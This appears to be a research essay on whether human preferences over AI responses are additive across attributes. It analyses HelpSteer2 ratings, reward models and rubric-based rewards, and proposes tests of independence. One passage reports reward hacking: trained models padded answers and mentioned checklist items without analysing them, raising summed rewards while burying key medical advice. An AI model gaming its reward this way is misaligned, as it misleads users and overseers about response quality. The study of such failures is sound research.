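The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness is partly due to their definitions, since a wrong answer rarely gives users what they wanted. It may also reflect a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) raises this possibility for second-language writing, where marks for single aspects correlate highly with overall marks. In that paper, language models' overall scores sometimes matched the human marks for an aspect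 better than the models' scores for that aspect did. To avoid halo effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. This may help, but when a judge reads the whole response, other qualities of the response can still affect the score.

Correlations also depend on which responses the researchers collected. HelpSteer, the earlier dataset, used similar guidelines but took all its responses from a single, weaker model. Its helpfulness ratings correlated with correctness at 0.853, with coherence at 0.635 and with verbosity at 0.256. HelpSteer2 also used more annotators per response, but that would tend to raise correlations by reducing noise in the ratings, so it can't explain why two of the three fell. Wang, Dong and colleagues take the fall for verbosity as a sign that verbosity had less influence on annotators' judgements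 of helpfulness. This doesn't follow, because the correlation would also be near zero if annotators cared a lot about verbosity but liked it in some responses and disliked it in others.

Preferential independence is a condition on preferences and doesn't depend on how often each combination of attributes occurs. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 45 are right and long, 45 wrong and short, 5 right and short, and 5 wrong and long. Correctness and length correlate at 0.8, but a rater who gives 2 points for being right and 1 for being long, then adds them, has additive preferences. If there were instead 25 responses of each kind, the correlation would be zero, but people who prefer long right answers and short wrong ones would still violate independence.

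A high correlation between attributes leaves some combinations of marks unobserved. From the published means, standard deviations and correlation, the average squared gap between a response's helpfulness and correctness marks is about 0.19. Any response whose marks are at least three points apart has a squared gap of at least 9, so such responses can make up at most about 2% of the dataset. Helpful but incorrect responses are a subset of these. Coherence presents a different problem, because most responses are at or near the top of the scale. A similar calculation shows that at most 14% can have a coherence of 2 or lower. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations are less common than others. The argument also concerns combinations for a fixed prompt. Even the 2 × 2 example needs four responses to the same prompt, and HelpSteer2 has only two.

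Because these combinations are missing, the ratings provide very little evidence about how people trade one attribute for another. If we swap the goodness score's weights for helpfulness and correctness, the weighted sum of the two correlates with the original sum at 0.999 across HelpSteer2's responses, even though a step of correctness is worth 1.23 steps of helpfulness under one set of weights and 0.81 under the other.

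*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends rubrics without redundant criteria, because "overlapping or correlated rubrics can distort aggregation". Removing a criterion is sensible when another describes the same property. But two criteria can also be correlated because they describe different properties that happened to occur together in the sampled responses. Removing one of these leaves out something people may care about, and the omission will matter as soon as a language model produces one property without the other.

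### Whether the list is complete

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose two responses had equal helpfulness marks. If the marks captured everything that matters to people, annotators would have no reason to prefer either response. The team suggests that the levels may be too coarse, so that two responses both deserve a 3 although one is better. Annotators may instead care about something the helpfulness mark leaves out, or errors in the marks may hide a real difference in helpfulness.

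The figure doesn't show that HelpSteer2's five attributes omit anything, because the pairs match only on helpfulness and the preferred response may have been more correct or less verbose. Testing premise 1 would require pairs that match on all five attributes, rated on scales fine enough that responses with the same rating don't differ on that attribute.

The way the team collected and combined the comparisons also inflates the figure. Annotators could say that one response was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid, but they couldn't say that the two were equally good. Three to five people compared each pair, and the team averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. Suppose that annotators who see no difference choose at random between the two "slightly better" options. With three annotators, all three agree 25% of the time, which counts as a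 consistent preference. With four, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always agree. HelpSteer2's responses had 3.41 annotators on average. If that average also applied to these pairs, and each had either three or five annotators, random choice alone would produce a consistent preference in about 40% of them.

Premise 1 also assumes that each response has a definite level on each attribute. Annotators agreed much less about coherence, complexity and verbosity than about helpfulness and correctness. Even the final figures overstate agreement, because the vendor and the team excluded about half of all annotations. They kept the three most similar annotations out of as many as five, and dropped responses on which the helpfulness marks still differed by more than 2 points. Selecting on helpfulness probably raised agreement on helpfulness and correctness more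 than on the other attributes. The figure for coherence is low partly because its mean is high. When almost every mark is a 4, annotators would often agree by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low. Still, if readers disagree about how coherent a response is, two responses with the same coherence mark may not be equally coherent to any one reader.

Adding attributes makes the list more complete but increases overlap. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes earlier work that considers both incompleteness and overlap inevitable. A list of criteria lets judges ignore anything not on it, and each new criterion can interfere with existing ones.

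### Removing a correlation with verbosity

ArmoRM subtracts a multiple, λ, of the verbosity score from each head's score to remove the correlation between them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues measured this correlation on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4, using Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the scores, not their values. The adjustment may well make the model's rankings less biased towards long responses, as intended, but it doesn't make the attributes separable.

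The helpfulness head in the 2 × 2 example shows why. If the four kinds of response are equally common, its scores for long responses (3 and 0) and short ones (2 and 1) both average 1.5, so their correlation with length is already zero. The correction therefore changes nothing, although the head scores right answers higher when they are long and wrong answers lower when they are long. If the reference dataset contained mostly right answers, the correlation would be positive and the same head would need a correction.

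The correction can even mix attributes that were separate. Suppose the correctness head responds only to correctness, but the correct responses in UltraFeedback tend to be more verbose. The head's score then correlates with verbosity, so λ is positive. If λ is 0.3, two equally correct responses with verbosity scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same correctness score before the correction and scores that differ by 0.18 after it.

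So the correlation alone doesn't show whether a head responds to verbosity. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of measuring how much reward models respond to length. Comparing the average rewards of long and short responses in existing datasets gave much larger effects than changing the length of the same response. They suggest that "length bias" may mostly result from the first method.

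### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Rewriting can also supply combinations that are missing from a dataset. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change one attribute of a response and nothing else, but it often made other changes too. In one experiment, they added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review start with a consonant. In one review, GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

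Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time and compare the two rewritten versions. When GPT-4o restored the initial vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the reward stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, as expected. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many errors the vowel reviews contained, while the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as the errors increased.

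The proof that this works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It also assumes that the reward is a sum of two parts, one for the properties that change by accident and one for everything else. This second assumption is itself a form of additivity, which is fairly harmless if the accidental changes are spelling corrections. But if rewriting for correctness also changes the length, a test of whether correctness and length are additive would assume part of its conclusion. A study with human raters can still use the basic idea by comparing rewritten responses only with other rewritten responses.

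Some attributes are much easier to rewrite than others. When GPT-4o made an answer about an author's tone more complex and then simpler again, the content survived both times. Making a list of five hit songs less helpful reduced it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." GPT-4o could not restore the songs from that sentence, and its "helpful" version only added a friendlier introduction. Changing sentiment sometimes changed the facts, as when vegetables that were "popular choices" became unpopular ones. Sentiment hardly applied to a neutral question about folding clothes, which GPT-4o rewrote to ask whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

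*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) changes responses along 15 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. To limit accidental changes to other attributes, a language model first finds the words relevant to one attribute and then edits around them. The paper also measures how many words changed and how much the meaning changed, but these measures don't show which attributes changed. For example, adding "not" changes the text very little but can make a true sentence false.

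*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two language models to judge whether rewrites of 50 response pairs changed only the target property. One of these models, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) grades each rewritten response on every criterion in its checklist, which is closer to what a test of additivity needs. But the same model rewrites and grades the responses, and the grading does not detect changes outside the checklist.

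*BiasReducer* (2026) makes a matched control rewrite for attributes such as verbosity, and subtracts the control's effect from the effect of the real rewrite. *DynaCF* (2026) creates versions of a response that keep the content but neutralise its formatting, length or tone. If it can't find a valid version, it sets the reward model's sensitivity to zero. That may be a reasonable default for training, but a test of additivity should treat such a case as a missing combination, not as evidence that the attribute has no effect.

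Editing responses with fixed rules makes fewer accidental changes than editing them with a language model. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a program makes a correct response incorrect by changing the final answer or one part of the code, and a verifier confirms that the result is wrong. A second edit adds a harmless prefix, so each original yields all four combinations of right or wrong, with or without the prefix. The correct version got the highest reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the domain. But in two of the four domains, the altered answer contradicts the reasoning above it, which also makes the response less coherent. The paper notes that this contradiction may affect the reward. A wrong but coherent response would need a faulty derivation as well.

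### Which attributes can be crossed

Better rewriting can produce combinations that are rare, but not ones that the definitions rule out. The table applies HelpSteer2's definitions to the first three pairs and to helpfulness and correctness.

| Pair | Can their levels occur together freely? |
|---|---|
| Correctness and verbosity | Largely. The guidelines explicitly allow a wrong answer to be succinct. |
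| Correctness and complexity | Largely. A writer can change the vocabulary and keep the content, though not in a one-word answer. |
| Correctness and coherence | Only in part. A wrong answer can be perfectly clear, but an incomprehensible one can't be completely correct. |
| Completeness and word count | Only within limits. Ten words can't cover 20 main points. |
| Helpfulness and correctness | No. A response that gets everything wrong can't be exactly what the user wanted. |
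| An overall score and the qualities it summarises | No. Changing enough of the qualities changes the score. |
| A criterion and its prerequisite | No. A response can't describe a source accurately without mentioning one. |

Even correctness and verbosity take care to separate. A writer who lengthens a wrong answer with more false claims also makes it more wrong. To change only its verbosity, the writer has to add relevant, true text that leaves the main error in place.

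Asking people to imagine the impossible combinations doesn't help, because they can't say how they'd rank an extremely helpful but completely incorrect response without changing what one of the words means. A developer can leave helpfulness out and use only attributes that can be crossed, at least over part of their range. But then everything that only the helpfulness mark covered needs its own attribute. In another example from HelpSteer2's guidelines, a user asks how to treat eczema, and the response suggests that the user's soul may be tainted. Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity don't measure how insulting that is.

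## Whether preferences over responses satisfy independence

A developer who keeps to attributes like correctness and length can come close to satisfying premise 2. Premise 3 requires that whether an answer is correct not affect people's preference about length or how much clarity they would give up for a shorter answer. This requirement seems to fail in some everyday cases. How much those cases weaken the argument depends on which of these two conditions fails, and on whether it fails in how people rank the responses or only in the numbers they assign to them.

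### Interactions that rescaling removes

Suppose people rate four responses to one prompt. The short wrong answer gets 1 point, the long wrong one 2, the short right one 4 and the long right one 8. These preferences are additive, although the attributes seem to interact because extra length adds 1 point to a wrong answer and 4 to a right one. The base-2 logarithms of the ratings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so on that scale extra length adds 1 in both cases. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the responses, and the theorem depends only on that order.

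This works because each rating is the product of two positive factors (1 or 4 for correctness, and 1 or 2 for length), and the logarithm of such a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms. The next table shows what happens when a factor isn't positive. The value of a response is again a correctness factor times a length factor. The length factor is 2 for a long response and 1 for a short one. The correctness factor is 1 for a right answer and changes from row to row for a wrong one.

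| Factor for a wrong answer | Right, long | Right, short | Wrong, long | Wrong, short | Can rescaling make the values additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes, the natural logarithms are 0.69, 0, 0 and −0.69 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No, length matters only in right answers |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | No, the preference about length reverses |

The bottom row has the same order as the 2 × 2 example, which no sum can represent. A sum can't represent the middle row either. People prefer the long right answer to the short one, so long would need a higher value than short, but they are indifferent between the two wrong answers, so long and short would also need equal values.

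Multiplication by zero violates independence only if people are exactly indifferent to the length of a wrong answer, so it is a more fragile violation than a reversal. If the factor for a wrong answer were 0.001, people would very slightly prefer the long wrong answer, and taking logarithms would make the values additive again. Correctness would then be worth ln 1,000, or 6.9, and length ln 2, or 0.69. A factor of 0.1 gives the same order but makes correctness worth only 2.3. Independence therefore holds when people are nearly indifferent, but the order of these four responses hardly limits how much correctness is worth.

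If rescaling the ratings to logarithms makes them additive, then the interval scale belongs to the logarithms. A developer who trains on the original ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 treats the step from 4 to 8 as four times the step from 1 to 2, although the two steps are equal on the logarithmic scale, so premise 5 fails.

### Detail in right and wrong answers

If people prefer more detail in a right answer and less in a wrong one, no rescaling of correctness and length can make an additive model fit their preferences, but different attributes might. Suppose we count true claims and false claims instead. The long right answer makes two true claims and the short right one makes one. The short wrong answer makes one false claim and the long wrong one makes two. Subtracting false claims from true claims gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which puts the long right answer first and the long wrong one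 last, as people do.

This repair can be tested, because a writer can combine any number of true claims with any number of false ones. For instance, it implies that the gain in clarity needed to make up for one more false claim is the same in a response with two true claims as in one with ten. That may well be wrong, if a single error makes readers distrust an otherwise accurate answer. The drawbacks are that someone has to find and count the claims, and that padding that asserts nothing needs its own attribute, since length is no longer one.

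There seems to be little direct evidence on whether raters reverse in this way. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, varied both length and correctness, but they asked people whether an explanation was correct, not which explanation they preferred. They gave 24 people 15 reasoning problems, each with an explanation by GPT-5, and planted an error in the conclusion of seven explanations. By their estimates, people recognised a wrong explanation as wrong 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. (Seven wrong explanations leave only two or three for each length, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the peak in the middle may come from the particular problems.)

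These error rates could hide a reversal in preferences. Suppose that everyone prefers detail in answers they believe and brevity in answers they don't. About seven in ten people would believe a wrong answer whether it was brief or detailed, so most would prefer the detailed version, as they would with a right answer. The majority's preferences would then satisfy independence for actual correctness, but only because most people had missed the error. A reward model trained on those preferences would learn to score detailed wrong answers above brief ones.

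Length may also affect how correct a response seems. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compared features of AI responses with the qualities participants saw in them, length was the strongest correlate of perceived factuality. An experiment that varies length while holding actual correctness fixed may therefore change perceived correctness.

### Helpfulness and harmful requests

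When a user asks how to build a bomb, a response that does more of what the user wants is worse. When the user asks for a cake recipe, it is better. This is a difference between prompts, and the argument already allows for it by fixing the prompt. For the bomb request, the value of helpfulness falls as its level rises, and for the recipe it rises. Independence can hold on each prompt. (ArmoRM's gate can only partly follow such a change, because its weights can't be negative.)

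Human ratings do vary between prompts. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, analysed more than 7,500 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 74 countries rated responses by 21 language models. More toxic responses got lower ratings overall, but users who wrote more toxic prompts rated toxic responses higher. Different people wrote those prompts, so the difference may come from the users as well as the prompts. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that inaccuracy counts against a response about 42% less when the prompt is one standard deviation closer to the kind that calls for long, heavily formatted answers. Neither result shows an interaction between two attributes of responses to the same prompt.

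Helpfulness and safety are more likely to interact within a single prompt when the request has both harmless and dangerous uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a material used in fireworks. People presumably prefer the more helpful of two responses that stay within safe limits, but if both responses give dangerous instructions, greater helpfulness may make no difference or make a response worse. In either case, helpfulness is not preferentially independent of safety.

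The OpenAI team used a reward for such prompts that multiplies a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. A response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.4 gets the same reward, 0.36, as one with h = 0.4 and s = 0.9. When both scores are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But a severe violation gets s = 0, which makes the reward 0 however helpful the response is.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the definition of helpfulness. A response can now be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal. This fixes a problem, since a good refusal can now score high on helpfulness and the attribute no longer has to count against a response to a harmful request. But the score is high if either kind of helpfulness is high, so it behaves more like a maximum than a sum. Better alternatives add a lot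 to a refusal but little to a response that already does everything the user asked. The new definition therefore moves an interaction inside the helpfulness attribute and brings that attribute closer to an overall judgment of the response.

OpenAI used this method in training GPT-5. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, it made responses to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. That comparison doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them.

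### Criteria that nothing else can offset

When a patient needs an ambulance, no amount of other good advice makes up for failing to say so. This could mean that nothing else about a response matters once it misses this criterion, which amounts to multiplying the rest of its score by zero and violates independence. It could also mean that every response that misses the criterion ranks below every response that meets it, while other merits still decide the order within each group. A sum can represent this second kind of order. If a rubric has ten other criteria worth 1 point each, a weight of 11 on the essential one is enough. Gunjal and colleagues' weights are too close together for this, since four optional criteria at 0.3 outweigh an essential one at 1.0, but an additive model with different weights would fix the problem.

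People probably do care about the other merits. If two replies both fail to mention the ambulance, and one also recommends a dangerous drug, hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. But the sum that represents these preferences is far from unique. No number of other merits matches the essential one, so restricted solvability fails, and giving the essential merit a weight of 1,100 produces the same order as giving it a weight of 11.

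*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the plain sum with conjunctive grouping, in which a response gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The method, ProRubric, sorts a medical rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group's weight. ProRubric then adds the weights the response has earned.

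The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward. They measured coverage (the score on each case's own detailed rubric) and appropriateness (the score on physician-written criteria not used in training). A language model judged both.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
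| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum of the criteria reduced appropriateness, and grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. This is weak evidence that people see the criteria as all-or-nothing, because partial credit and a single overall score did about as well. The researchers don't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule.

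A test before training suggests that grouping mainly stopped the reward from rising when an answer named a checklist item without analysing it. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the effect on each reward. Adding such a mention raised the summed reward by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the key advice lowered the summed reward by 0.9 points and the grouped reward by 0.8. A paraphrase with the same meaning also moved each reward by about 1 point, so grouping had not made the key advice essential to a high reward.

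That is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without writing better responses. A sum can be hacked even if it matches people's preferences over its own criteria exactly. Some criteria are much easier to meet than others of equal worth, and the list may omit qualities that get worse when a model pursues the easy ones. Here the trained model wrote four times as much as before and often buried the advice that mattered, which no criterion in the rubric forbade. This looks more like a failure of premise 1 than of premise 3. Training on a sum also lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine but raised it by 16.0 in writing, so addition alone can't explain the drop. In one attempt, a reweighted sum scored 25.3 on appropriateness, which suggests that adjusting the weights isn't enough either.

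A gate on essential criteria is stricter than grouping. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the reward for answers to questions about images is the weighted sum, unless the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, in which case the reward is 0. Compared with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checks only the final answer, the method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 with three sets of training data. But that baseline has no rubric, so the gains may come from the extra criteria rather than the gate.

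Zeros also discard information. Fan and colleagues observe that yes-or-no judgements produce many ties. When ProRubric used a single group, all the responses got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, and GRPO can't learn from such sets. Developers have to weigh this loss against the protection from hacking, whatever people's preferences are.

### Criteria that depend on other criteria

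If a response can't meet one criterion without meeting another, some combinations of scores are impossible, and the problem lies with premise 2. In other cases the combination is possible, but one criterion should count only under certain conditions. For example, skilful use of evidence shouldn't count if it supports a false claim, and a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. If the criterion counts for nothing when its condition isn't met, its score is again being multiplied by zero.

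A partial discount violates independence less obviously. Suppose accuracy and evidence are worth 1 point each and a friendly tone 0.8, but evidence is worth only 0.6 when the response is inaccurate. Meeting any one criterion always improves the response, so each criterion satisfies independence on its own. Among accurate responses, one with only evidence added scores higher than one with only a friendly tone added (2.0 to 1.8). Among inaccurate responses, the one with only evidence scores lower (0.6 to 0.8). The trade-off between evidence and tone therefore depends on accuracy, so independence fails for that pair, and no rescaling can restore it.

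Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, built such discounts into a reward called GEAR. For each rubric, a graph links criteria to the ones they depend on. If the judge gives a dependent criterion the score p, and the criterion it depends on has the adjusted score q, then its own adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ).

The number λ is the share of the score that remains when the other criterion fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that applies only in certain contexts. With p = 0.9, q = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the adjusted score is 0.54. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

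The researchers trained two language models with this reward and with three alternatives that used the same rubrics. The first alternative is the plain sum. The second is also a plain sum, but with each condition written into the text of the dependent criterion. The third, hard gating, gives a dependent criterion no credit unless the response meets the criterion it depends on. The table gives average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

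| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into the criteria, then a weighted sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Rewriting the criteria closes a little over half the gap between the plain sum and GEAR, and it leaves the reward additive over the new criteria. Because rewriting and hard gating express nearly the same view of what deserves credit, people's preferences can hardly explain why rewriting did better than the plain sum and hard gating did worse. The difference more likely comes from how the judge's errors spread, since one mistaken verdict under hard gating can remove all the credit that depends on it, while GEAR reduces the effect of such mistakes.

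GEAR also lowers the weight of dependent criteria in general. Even when the judge found that a response met both criteria in a link, the dependent one kept only 27% of its score on average. Random links scored slightly lower than the plain sum on the medical benchmark, so it matters which criteria GEAR discounts. But a plain sum with fixed, lower weights on the same criteria might capture part of the gain without any interaction.

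In 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, people preferred the response from the model trained with GEAR to the one from the model trained with the plain sum. This is good support for the GEAR-trained model, but we can infer little from it about how those people would trade evidence for tone, because the pairs did not vary one criterion at a time.

### A strict order of priority

A dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. People might judge responses the same way, by correctness first and by brevity only when two responses are equally correct. Such a lexicographic order satisfies preferential independence. Shorter is better at every level of correctness, and more correct is better at every length. The order violates the idea behind the Archimedean condition, because no cut in length makes up for even the smallest loss of correctness. (In the algebraic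 theorem the problem already appears in restricted solvability. No level of correctness makes a 300-word response exactly as good as a 310-word one, so the construction can't even start a standard sequence.)

If both attributes vary continuously, no numerical score, additive or not, can represent this order. Each level of correctness would need its own interval of values, from its longest response up to its shortest. The intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that lies in none of the others. This is impossible because a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

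This problem disappears on rating scales. With levels from 0 to 4, both 5 × correctness + brevity and 500 × correctness + brevity give the right order, so the order hardly limits the size of a step in correctness.

The choice of weight still matters in training. Suppose the marks are yes or no, and one response is right and short, one is right and long, and one is wrong and short. If correctness has a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If correctness instead has a weight of 100, the order is the same but the advantages are 0.72, 0.70 and −1.41, which almost removes the incentive to be brief.

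Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, avoid a total score. They first train copies of one model as specialists, each in a particular objective such as correct reasoning or conciseness. The model being trained then answers a mathematics problem, and the method checks the answer against the objectives in order of priority. It takes a correction from the specialist for the first objective on which the answer falls short, and removes any part that works against higher-priority specialists before applying it.

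With four specialists, the combined model kept 90.6% of the accuracy gain from specialisation and 88.6% of the gain in correct reasoning. Other methods of producing a single model kept at most 57.1% and 63.5%, respectively. The combined model did less well on lower priorities, keeping 28.0% of the gain in conciseness and becoming slightly worse than the starting model at checking its work and at efficiency.

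The researchers chose the order of priority themselves, so the results don't show that people judge responses lexicographically. Nor do they show that a sum can't put correctness first. One baseline normalised three rewards within each group of responses and added them with weights of 25 for correctness and 1 each for reasoning quality and conciseness. Correctness is yes or no, so a weight of 25 is enough to rank every right answer in a group above every wrong one. Accuracy still fell, from 71.1% to 70.0%. A likely reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, only the rewards for reasoning quality and conciseness affect the update. A specialist can still correct a wrong answer in such a group, so the method's advantage may come from better teaching, which doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the answers.

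### What it costs to keep the sum

A defender of additivity can reply that the hard cases only show that someone chose the wrong attributes or weights. This reply deserves to be taken seriously, because dropping the sum can add many parameters. *PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on combining criteria in decision analysis, notes that a general model of interactions among n criteria has 2ⁿ − 2 values to determine. For 11 criteria that is 2,046 values, compared with 10 for a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1.

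Dependent criteria can be merged into one attribute while the reward stays additive. For example, if accuracy and use of evidence are each either met or unmet, they can become one attribute with four levels, one for each combination. ProRubric does something similar by grouping criteria and keeping its reward additive over the groups. The theorem can still be used to assign values to the merged levels, as long as there are other attributes to trade off against them.

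But merging can leave few attributes. GEAR's medical rubrics average 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links between them, and a dependent criterion has links to about 1.4 criteria it depends on. If that last figure holds for the medical rubrics, about 8 of the 11.5 criteria depend on another one. Each merged attribute must include at least one criterion that depends on no other, so merging would leave at most three or four attributes. If it leaves only one, the scale is ordinal.

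Setting weights separately for each prompt accounts for differences between requests. *Not All Criteria Matter* has a language model compare the criteria for a prompt in pairs and derives weights from its answers. These weights predicted preferences better than equal weights on six benchmarks. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of France, and equal weights favour a response that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing over one that says Paris.

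Suppose the rubric has only these three criteria, and the language model ranks correctness above the other two, which it treats as equal. The method then gives correctness α times the weight of each of the others, where the developer picks α in advance. The right answer wins only if α is greater than 2. The result therefore depends on the developer's choice of α, because the comparisons determine only the order of importance.

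Giving each prompt its own weights can't explain a reversal within one prompt, and it gives up a common unit across prompts. It also makes additivity very hard to refute. With five attributes and weights of either sign, some set of weights will reproduce any ranking of six responses, unless all six score vectors lie in a common hyperplane. If each prompt may have its own weights, HelpSteer2's pairs can contradict a weighted sum only when people prefer one of two responses with identical scores or, if weights can't be negative, when they prefer a response that scores no higher on any attribute.

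Redefining an attribute carries the same risk. "Suitable length" makes the 2 × 2 preferences additive, but if people judge whether a length is suitable by asking which response they like better, no preference could contradict additivity. Counting true and false claims is safer because it can be done before anyone states a preference. Additivity is testable only if developers fix the attributes before they look at the preferences and collect more responses to each prompt than the weights alone can fit.

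## Tests of the independence conditions on preference data

Once the attributes are fixed and each prompt has enough responses, a researcher can test additivity on people or on a reward model. To test people, the researcher has them choose between responses with known levels of each attribute, which bears on premise 3. To test a reward model, the researcher gives it the same responses and checks how it ranks them by reward. This ranking shows whether the model is additive over correctness and length themselves, as premise 5 requires.

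Testing a model's reward against its own head scores is pointless, because the reward is a weighted sum of those scores and is therefore additive over them whatever the heads respond to. A head's score can also be a poor measure of its attribute. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave to right and wrong responses in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark of responses that vary in correctness and style. The correctness scores separated right from wrong responses on safety prompts, but in mathematics and code the two groups largely overlapped.

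### A protocol for one prompt

The summaries used earlier to explain the theorem can serve as an example here. Each states 10, 12 or 15 main points correctly and is 220, 300 or 400 words long, which makes nine combinations.

1. Write several versions of each of the nine summaries, and have people who take no other part in the study confirm the levels. Rewriting one attribute often changes others, so a result that appears in only one version is probably an accident of wording.
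2. Show raters two summaries at a time and ask which is better. Vary which one is on the left and the order of the pairs. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes tests for whether position or order affected the choices.
3. Give each rater some pairs twice, to see how often people contradict themselves.
4. Check that the choices are transitive.
5. Check independence on every 2 × 2 sub-table, meaning any two levels of correctness combined with any two lengths. There are nine of these.
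6. Check double cancellation on the whole table.

The nine summaries form 36 pairs, but only 21 need to be tested. In 18 pairs, the summaries share a length or a level of correctness, and these pairs test independence. In nine more, one summary is better on both attributes, so the outcome follows from the first 18 and transitivity. The last nine trade correctness against length, and double cancellation depends on only three of them.

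The next table passes independence but fails double cancellation. It ranks the nine summaries from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| | 220 words | 300 words | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 right | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 right | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 right | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks get worse along every row and down every column, so all nine sub-tables satisfy independence. The three pairs that matter for double cancellation are these:

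- 15 right in 300 words (rank 2) beats 12 right in 220 words (rank 3), so going from 12 to 15 points is worth more than cutting 300 words to 220.
- 12 right in 400 words (rank 7) beats 10 right in 300 words (rank 8), so going from 10 to 12 points is worth more than cutting 400 words to 300.
- 10 right in 220 words (rank 5) beats 15 right in 400 words (rank 6), so going from 10 to 15 points is worth less than cutting 400 words to 220.

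If values add, the first two choices imply the opposite of the third. A rater with additive preferences can agree with any one or two of the three choices, but not with all or none of them. The violation is also narrow, because swapping the summaries ranked 5 and 6 would make the whole order additive.

With three attributes, the researcher tests joint independence instead of double cancellation. Joint independence requires independence for pairs of attributes as well as single ones. The smallest design has two levels of each attribute, which makes eight responses.

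### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test provides little support for additivity if almost any ranking would pass it. Four responses in a 2 × 2 table can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, and 8 of these satisfy independence, so a random ranking has a one in three chance of passing. For nine responses in a 3 × 3 table, the chance is one in 240. Requiring double cancellation as well lowers the chance only slightly, to one in 280.

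Random rankings are a weak baseline, however. Nearly everyone prefers a more correct summary, and if they also agree about length, independence holds for that reason alone. A more useful test is how many of the orders that satisfy independence are also additive. Mallows and Vanderbei (2015) counted these orders in *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?*, while working on an unrelated statistical problem. The table gives their counts for orders in which the better direction on each attribute is fixed. The last row comes from a separate calculation for three attributes.

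| Design | Responses | Orders with fixed directions | Additive orders | Share additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 42 | 36 | 86% |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 462 | 295 | 64% |
| 3 × 5 | 15 | 6,006 | 2,583 | 43% |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 24,024 | 6,660 | 28% |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 48 | 12 | 25% |

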